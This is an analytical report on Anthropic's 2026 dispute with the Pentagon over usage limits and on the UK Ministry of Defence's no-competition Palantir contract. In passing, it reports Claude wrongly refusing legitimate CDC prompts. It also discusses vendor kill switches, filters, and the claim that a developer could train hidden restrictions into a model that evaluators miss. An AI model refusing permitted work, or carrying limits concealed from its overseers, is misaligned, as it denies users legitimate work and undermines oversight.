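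On February 26 Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. A Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither of the disputed uses, according to a Fox News article carried by the radio station WFMD. If so, the limits would have had little effect on the military at the time, and the argument was mainly about who would decide on such uses later.

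### The designation

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, and he barred every military contractor from doing any business with it. The formal decision followed on March 3.

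Congress wrote the supply chain laws to keep saboteurs and spies out of government computer systems. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* called their use against an American company unprecedented. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argued that Congress did not intend such powers to force a company to accept terms it had rejected.

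Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, that it had asked for an approval role in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later explained that the approval role referred to a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that account is right, his worry was reasonable, because commanders would not want to call a supplier during an operation.

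Other evidence suggests that officials were less alarmed. On March 4, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth also treated Claude as a danger in one threat and as indispensable in the other. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a military that depends on a product has more to fear from a supplier that might withhold it. That risk is a reason to find a second supplier, but it does not show that the first one is a saboteur.

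### Taking Claude out

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. Claude was by then part of the Maven targeting system. US forces used Claude in the bombing of Iran after Hegseth's ban, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. The Pentagon later planned to finish removing Claude from classified work by October.

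Units and contractors had to find every tool that relied on Claude and test a replacement. Contractors also had to work out how far the ban reached. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that the ban was much narrower than the one in Hegseth's post. Contractors could still use Claude on work for other customers, and even to write software for a military system under a general license.

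According to a Washington Post report cited by Tillipman, commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. Anthropic therefore had less of a veto than Hegseth claimed. A supplier's last resort is to withdraw its product, and the government might not have allowed that. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

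### The deals with other companies

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks hours after Hegseth's post. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later acknowledged that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified work.

Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On March 2 Altman published new wording on surveillance. The revised agreement had still not been formally signed the next day, according to sources cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

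The table compares Anthropic's terms with what is public about OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI has released only excerpts, so its column relies largely on the company's own description.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most limits dropped, two kept | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
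| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No use to direct autonomous weapons, defined through existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Other limits | None that it insisted on | No high-stakes automated decisions, and a new agreement needed before Pentagon intelligence agencies can use it |
| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic would have kept a say | The Pentagon, with any dispute settled afterward |
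| Control once the model is in use | Cannot see prompts, or change or shut down a deployed model | Runs only in the cloud, where OpenAI says it monitors use and updates its filters |
| Company staff | No public term | Engineers can work alongside combat commands |

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, considers the word "intentionally" a weak point in OpenAI's surveillance clause. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and it also produced profiles of fifty Americans, the Pentagon could say that nobody intended to monitor them. The clause would be stronger if it defined domestic surveillance to include results like these.

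The limit on autonomous weapons depends partly on Pentagon policy, which does not require a person to approve each shot. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether a later policy change would loosen the limit.

Anthropic's written limits were stricter than OpenAI's, but it had no technical means of enforcing them. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI accepted looser wording but says it kept monitoring and filters that could block a request immediately. If that description is accurate, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because it feared the company's control over its model, then signed with OpenAI, which has more control over its own. The contract's "System Oversight" section might show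 whether the description is accurate, but the government redacted all of it.

Altman said the government might tolerate the filters because OpenAI's models were good. He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon in effect, "We'll do whatever you want." A company that keeps a limit risks losing work to one that does not. The papers released so far on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but they do not include those companies' classified agreements.

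### A request for fewer refusals

Language models refuse some requests because their makers trained them to or added filters. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, September 2026) was the first article to publish a contract document about these refusals. The document described OpenAI models "designed for national security use cases" that would have "minimal refusal rates".

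OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract did not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that the document was not final. A Pentagon spokesman then said that no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. The matching passage in the February 27 agreement is redacted.

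Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the language, so the document is good evidence of what the buyer wanted. It is not good evidence that OpenAI agreed. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it disclosed, but the papers came from the government.)

The request could be meant to prevent mistaken refusals. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military analyst asking about explosives or nerve agents would run into the same trouble. But "minimal" covers both mistaken and justified refusals, and the Pentagon did not specify in the document which kinds of prompts it had in mind. Officials could have listed the tasks the model must perform and tested it on those.

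### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged its actions in separate courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military supply during a war.

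Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion.

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | A 2010 law on the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | A 2018 law on the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate one |
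| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the military has deployed it | Yes, by training restrictions into it |
| Had restrictions blocked government work? | Only the commercial version at the disease agency, and Anthropic had addressed it | Yes, more than once |
| What about the overseas operation? | An executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use, but Amodei confirmed that Anthropic did not object | The dispute left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform |
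| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to respond |

The difference in wording between the laws may explain part of the disagreement, because it is easier to call a domestic supplier "any person" than "an adversary". The judges also focused on different risks. Lin considered what Anthropic could do to a model already on military networks, and by then the government had largely dropped its claim about a backdoor. Katsas considered what the company builds into a model before delivery. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that he told the lawyers at the May hearing to forget the "kill switch", because the Pentagon would still face an unpredictable model.

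Every frontier model is unpredictable, however, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than others. Its only objection specific to Anthropic was that it distrusted the company. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, pointed to a "very real prospect of new red lines". A company with strong views about warfare might train them into its next model in ways that testers would miss, but there was little evidence that Anthropic would do so secretly, since it had argued for its limits openly and at length.

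Lin set aside the first designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but agreed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. The D.C. Circuit left the second designation in force, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.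 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch.

### The October 2026 guidance

On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent acquisition leaders guidance on buying language models. The guidance carries out a 2025 order by President Trump titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Models must be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and not favor "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

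*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with the memo. The office that wants the model uses one to choose how much information to demand. The other two supply wording for the invitation to bid and for the contract. Officials must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies, but the guidance acknowledges that a firm further from the original developer will have less to give. A reseller, for example, may be unable to explain how the developer trained the model.

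The truthfulness principle matters to a military because an intelligence analyst needs a model that admits when it does not know something. But the evidence will come mainly from the seller, and Harper does not mention any test the Pentagon will run itself. The guidance also shows that the government is willing to control a model's behavior by contract. In January the government told officials to avoid models with limits set by their makers, and in October it gave them templates for setting its own limits.

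### Who should set the limits

Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, wrote that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. He objected to a supplier of something essential keeping control over lawful military uses. An article on the legal site Lawfare shows that the principle need not favor one party, since a future president might want to drop xAI if it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

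This argument strongly supports letting the Pentagon buy from someone else, which Anthropic and both courts accepted, but it is weaker as a case for punishing the company that refuses. It also assumes that "lawful" is a real limit, but the government is usually the first to interpret the law and often the only one to do so before a model is used.

Anthropic's supporters argue that a maker may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Engineers set load limits for aircraft because they know where the wings will break, and Amodei likewise based his proposals on how Claude fails. This information is useful for decisions about autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon might not get it elsewhere. But a military can decide to exceed a load limit in an emergency, and it may have good reason to prefer an unreliable weapon to none. The Lawfare article also raises the questions of whether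 autonomous weapons might reduce casualties and whether agencies might need AI analysis of public information to find real threats. Anthropic's answers to these questions bind the public no more than Hegseth's do.

Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should decide such matters, and that neither side should settle them by contract. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can rewrite it in private, or on social media, as OpenAI did. If the Pentagon broke a term, the company could usually only complain afterward, perhaps years later. Under an other transaction agreement, it would not have the standard disputes procedure unless it had negotiated one.

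The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) supports regulating military AI through contracts. It argues that procurement lets governments turn legal goals into technical requirements while engineers are still designing a system, whereas a weapons review assesses only whether the system's use is lawful. Tillipman's argument is stronger on surveillance and targeting, where the terms affect people who are not party to the contract. A law could define domestic surveillance for every supplier, so that no company could gain an advantage by accepting weaker terms. Until Congress passes one, the Pentagon's standard clauses will serve many of the purposes of a law, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) predicted that they would spread beyond the military.

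Each party had a commercial or bargaining interest in the principle it defended. Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company, and the boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. But Anthropic also told the court that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, so refusing was an expensive way to gain publicity. OpenAI, Google and xAI could take over work that Anthropic lost. The Pentagon gained bargaining power over all of them, because suppliers now know what happened to Anthropic when it asked for an exception.

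## Britain's Ministry of Defence and Palantir

When Anthropic insisted on limits that the Pentagon disliked, the Pentagon could turn to competing AI companies. Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded in December 2025 that it could not reasonably replace Palantir, whose software its staff use to analyze data and plan operations. It gave the company a three-year contract worth £240.6 million without a competition. Under Britain's procurement law and its rules on officials who leave for industry, the ministry had to give its reasons in public, which Feinberg did not do in the "Funding Palantir" memo. Outsiders learned those reasons only after the ministry had decided.

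### From separate contracts to one agreement

The ministry had worked with Palantir for about a decade before 2022, mostly through separate contracts. In March 2022, for example, the Royal Navy signed a one-year contract worth £10 million through a list of pre-approved suppliers, according to the Ministry of Defence (2022). That November, the ministry combined such deals into one "enterprise agreement" covering the whole department.

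The Ministry of Defence (2023) valued the agreement at £75.2 million over three years in its contract notice. Officials had not advertised the contract, and they published the notice in April 2023, more than four months after the agreement began. They gave only the standard explanation that a contract can be awarded without advertising in cases such as a single capable supplier or an unforeseen emergency, and did not say which applied. The ministry later said it had wanted better value from its existing contracts, much as the US Army did when it combined its Palantir contracts in 2025.

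In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, Defence Secretary John Healey and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, announced a "strategic partnership". According to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, Palantir would invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain and work with the military to develop AI tools for intelligence and targeting. The new contract followed in December.

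| Agreement | Period | Value | Ground for having no competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First enterprise agreement, awarded November 2022 | December 2022 to November 2025 | £75.2 million | Standard wording about a single supplier or an emergency |
| Strategic partnership, announced September 18, 2025 | Five years for the work it may lead to | No committed spending, but "opportunities" worth up to £750 million | None needed, because it is not a contract |
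| Second enterprise agreement, signed December 30, 2025 | April 2026 to March 2029 | £240.6 million | Two grounds in the Procurement Act 2023 |

### Dependence as a legal ground

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 allows a *direct award*, a contract made without competition, only on listed grounds. The ministry relied on two from the act's Schedule 5. Paragraph 6 applies when, for technical reasons, only one supplier is possible and there is no reasonable alternative. Paragraph 7 applies when replacing an existing supplier would mean receiving something different from or incompatible with what the buyer already has, causing "disproportionate technical difficulties".

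In the Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025), a notice published on December 17, officials said that only Palantir could license and fully support the architecture beneath their data analysis. A new supplier would have to rebuild it and get security approval again, and staff would need retraining. Officials expected switching to be expensive, disrupt current operations and make it harder to work with NATO allies.

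These are good reasons not to change supplier in the middle of a war plan, but they all result from earlier purchases from Palantir. Paragraph 7 in effect makes vendor lock-in a lawful reason to skip a competition, so a company that is hard to replace has a stronger claim to the next contract. Officials could satisfy the paragraph without showing that Palantir's product was better than a rival's.

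David Allen Green, a former government procurement lawyer, blames the ministry rather than the company in Empty City's *Land and Expand*. The 2022 contract ran for three years, but Palantir's press release described a digital transformation lasting until 2030. The contract included an unpublished schedule titled "Exit Management Plan", which should have prepared the ministry to invite other bidders. Green infers from the 2025 award that any plan was too weak to make a competition possible. The inference is reasonable, though officials might have had a workable plan and preferred not to use it.

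Luke Pollard, the minister responsible for the defense industry, answered questions about lock-in on February 10, 2026. According to Hansard's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), the official record of the debate, he said that the ministry's data stayed in Britain under its own control and that Palantir could change nothing without the ministry's consent. Asked for an exit strategy, he said that the ministry kept all contracts under constant review. Control of the data protects the ministry against misuse and would help another supplier take over, but the ministry would still have to pay to rebuild the architecture.

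The new agreement costs about £80 million a year, compared with £25 million under the old one. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat member of Parliament, accused the company of raising its price. The ministry may be buying more software for more people, but it has not published a breakdown, so it is unclear whether he is right.

Pollard has also given two accounts of how the partnership related to the contract. In the February debate he said the ministry had negotiated the partnership "as part of the development of the new enterprise agreement", and he listed Palantir's investment among the benefits. Seventeen days later he wrote that officials had negotiated the agreement after the partnership, through separate formal procedures (Ministry of Defence, 2026). He added that Healey's briefing for the September meeting with Karp mentioned the coming agreement, but that the two men did not discuss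 it. The order matters because, as Green points out, a company's promise to invest elsewhere in the economy should not help it win a contract.

### Meetings and a lobbying firm

In February 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, visited Palantir's Washington office with Peter Mandelson, then Britain's ambassador. They toured the building, joined a question session with staff and met Karp. Palantir was a client of Global Counsel, a lobbying firm in which Mandelson held shares. According to one member of Parliament in Hansard's *Point of Order* (2026), the Cabinet Office confirmed in October 2025 that no minutes of the meeting existed.

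Pollard told the Commons that Mandelson "had no influence on the decision to award this contract" and that the decision was Healey's alone. In a written answer that month, he said the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the technology department had approved the agreement before the ministry signed it. Both statements can be true, since other departments may approve a decision without making it. Julian Smith, a Conservative, replied that he was concerned about the run-up to the decision. Without minutes, nobody can check what Starmer and Karp discussed, but there is no evidence that they discussed the contract.

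Palantir also met six cabinet ministers in 2025, according to an investigation by the news site openDemocracy, which Progressive International republished as *The great Ministry of Defence-to-Palantir pipeline* (2026). Ministers routinely meet large suppliers, as Pollard said, and a Conservative defense secretary met Karp in 2021.

### The software-buying review

Palantir's influence on the buying rules is better documented. In June 2025 the ministry set up the Defence Industrial Joint Council, where ministers and officials meet lobbyists, trade unionists and the heads of about a dozen companies. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, is a member. The council does not publish its records, but the newsletter Democracy for Sale obtained some through freedom of information requests.

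Amin and Geoghegan (2026) reported in *Revealed* that the ministry asked Palantir and five other council members in September 2025 how it could buy software faster. Mosley presented their report, "The Need for Speed", to Pollard in February 2026. It recommended cutting paperwork, letting lower-ranking officials approve deals and allowing the ministry to "scale proven contracts without new competitions". The ministry rejected only one of the report's 35 recommendations outright, and by May officials had recorded "significant progress" on the rest.

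The report cannot have caused the £240.6 million award, which came first. The other five members may have wanted the same changes, and even Susan Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption agreed that defense purchases needed to be faster. But she objected to asking suppliers instead of independent experts, and warned that some of the changes would favor established companies. Companies that already have a proven contract benefit most from being free to expand it, and Palantir then had one of the ministry's largest software contracts.

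### The notices and the missing contract

The Procurement Act requires a *transparency notice* before most direct awards, so that the public can see the buyer's reasons. The ministry published its notice on December 17, 2025. It made the decision the same day, according to its award notice (Ministry of Defence, 2025). Competitors then had a "standstill" of eight working days to go to court before the ministry signed. It ran over Christmas and ended on December 30, when the ministry signed.

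One peer told the House of Lords that everyone had known the old agreement would expire in 2025 and that British companies were understood to be interested in bidding, according to Hansard. The ministry never invited bids, so nobody knows what those companies could have offered. To challenge the award, a rival had to show that the ministry was wrong about its own technical difficulties, using little more than the short explanation in the notice.

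The law also requires departments to publish the contract itself within 90 days or announce that they are withholding it. In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), officials instead offered a redacted copy "upon request". Amin (2026) reported in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* on November 12 that the contract was still unpublished, more than six months after the deadline. An official called this an "admin error", and the ministry promised to publish it "imminently". The failure may be unrelated to Palantir, since Transparency International found that departments had not published three in ten contracts signed under the act.

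The ministry published the measures it will use to judge Palantir's performance every three months. They cover whether the platform is available, how quickly the company responds to faults, whether it meets individual programs' deadlines, and social commitments such as creating jobs. None directly concerns the accuracy of the analysis that commanders receive, although individual programs may set their own standards for that.

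Total spending is also uncertain. Amin cites a Financial Times report that the ministry had spent £186 million on Palantir over ten years beyond its published contracts. Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, counted at least £992 million spent or committed across the whole government, including a £330 million health service contract.

### Officials who joined Palantir

Britain's Business Appointment Rules require ministers and officials to seek advice before taking certain jobs after leaving government. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), an independent watchdog, advised on the most senior people's cases, and departments decided the rest.

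Laurence Lee was the ministry's second most senior civil servant from 2021 to 2023. He met Palantir nine times while in the post, according to *Business Appointment Application* (2024) by the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). After Christmas 2022 he decided to look for a private job in technology, and he then approached Palantir. The ministry told the committee that it had chosen to combine its Palantir contracts before Lee arrived, and that he had no direct part in the 2022 agreement. It had also turned down the one new product Palantir pitched through him. On that basis the committee saw only a limited risk that the Palantir job was a reward.

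The committee still made Lee wait at least six months after leaving his post before joining Palantir. It also barred him for two years from working on British defense for the company or dealing with the government on its behalf. This is stricter in one respect than US law, which generally lets former officials advise an employer behind the scenes. But former American officials who break the US rules can go to prison, while the committee could not punish anyone.

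In June 2025 Damian Parmenter, who had led the ministry's work on a security pact with Australia and the United States, received similar conditions for a job at Palantir. The company promised that its lawyers would train him in the restrictions and tell his colleagues about them, according to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025). The committee therefore relied on Palantir to control a risk that the ministry had described.

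Barnaby Kistruck, the ministry's director of industrial strategy, told the joint council's first meeting that it would emphasize procurement reform. He left on August 31, 2025, and joined Palantir nine days later. OpenDemocracy understood that he had played a key role in writing the government's defense review and industrial strategy, both of which favored greater use of AI. It did not suggest that he had done anything wrong. ACOBA dealt only with officials at least one rank above him, according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*, so the ministry would have handled his case.

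Palantir told openDemocracy that all its staff must follow the advice they receive under the rules. The ministry said it carries out comprehensive due diligence and investigates reported breaches. Pollard also wrote that no ministers or former officials "with prior links to Palantir" had taken part in the award, according to the Ministry of Defence. That assurance does not cover officials who shaped policy before joining the company.

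According to Prospect's *The defence industry's revolving door* (2026), the ministry approved all 106 requests to take outside jobs that it considered over three financial years. It attached conditions to some and recorded no breaches. Most of the jobs may have been harmless. But Prospect also cites a report in The Times that a former brigadier attended meetings with the arms company Elbit about an army contract during his cooling-off period, so the lack of recorded breaches is weak evidence that nobody broke the rules.

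The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) closed on October 13, 2025. The Civil Service Commission now advises on applications from senior officials, and the prime minister's ethics adviser handles those from ministers (UK government, 2025, *ACOBA's closure*). Departments still handle the vast majority of applications (Stuart, 2025, *Advising on exits*). ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, warned that reorganizing the system was not enough (Markson, 2025, *The end of Acoba*). In June 2026, the commission began consulting on changes to the rules.

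### Parliament and the auditors

Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, who chairs the House of Commons Defence Committee, asked Pollard in the February debate why the usual competition had not taken place. Pollard replied that the law allowed a direct award and that there was a "robust technical justification" for using Palantir. The legal ground he gave was already public, and he did not say whether officials had surveyed the market.

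The science and health committees have gone further on Palantir's civilian work, both urging the government to use a break clause in the health service contract, according to Amin. The science committee also cited Palantir as an example of vendor lock-in.

Hawley has called for the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, to review whether the ministry follows its conflict-of-interest rules. The office has a legal right to see departments' papers, so it could read the exit plan and the conflicts assessment that the ministry says it prepared. It cannot question the merits of government policy, so it could examine whether the ministry got good value from Palantir, but not whether the armed forces should want AI to speed up their targeting.

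### Would a domestic supplier be different?

Some European governments have turned away from Palantir because it is American. Switzerland rejected a deal after a report commissioned by its army found a risk of US intelligence gaining access to the data. Palantir said there was "no truth to it whatsoever". Denmark's intelligence services are looking for a replacement because of Trump's demands for Greenland, according to Intelligence Online, a trade publication cited by openDemocracy. Wrigley similarly wants British companies to be able to compete for such work.

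A British supplier would address the worry that a foreign government might read the data or cut off the software, but it would probably have at least as much influence over the ministry as Palantir. Prospect found that BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, had hired 18 former defense officials and officers in about a decade, compared with six former government specialists at Palantir. BAE also met ministers more often than any other private company between 2012 and 2023, according to research by the Campaign Against Arms Trade. The government also has reason to favor domestic companies because it promotes their exports and wants the jobs.

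Helsing, a newer German company that sells military AI and drones, has also recruited people from government and the armed forces. In November 2023 it hired a special adviser who had left the ministry three months earlier, and by February 2024 he had returned there for a meeting with the company. Two former ministers also advise Helsing, and a former head of the armed forces sits on its advisory board. Prospect found no evidence that any of them broke the rules.

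Changing suppliers would reduce the seller's influence only if the ministry also made it easier to switch again, by owning the connections between its systems and testing whether another company could take them over. If a British firm replaced Palantir in 2029 on the same terms, the ministry could use paragraph 7 to give that firm a direct award in 2032.
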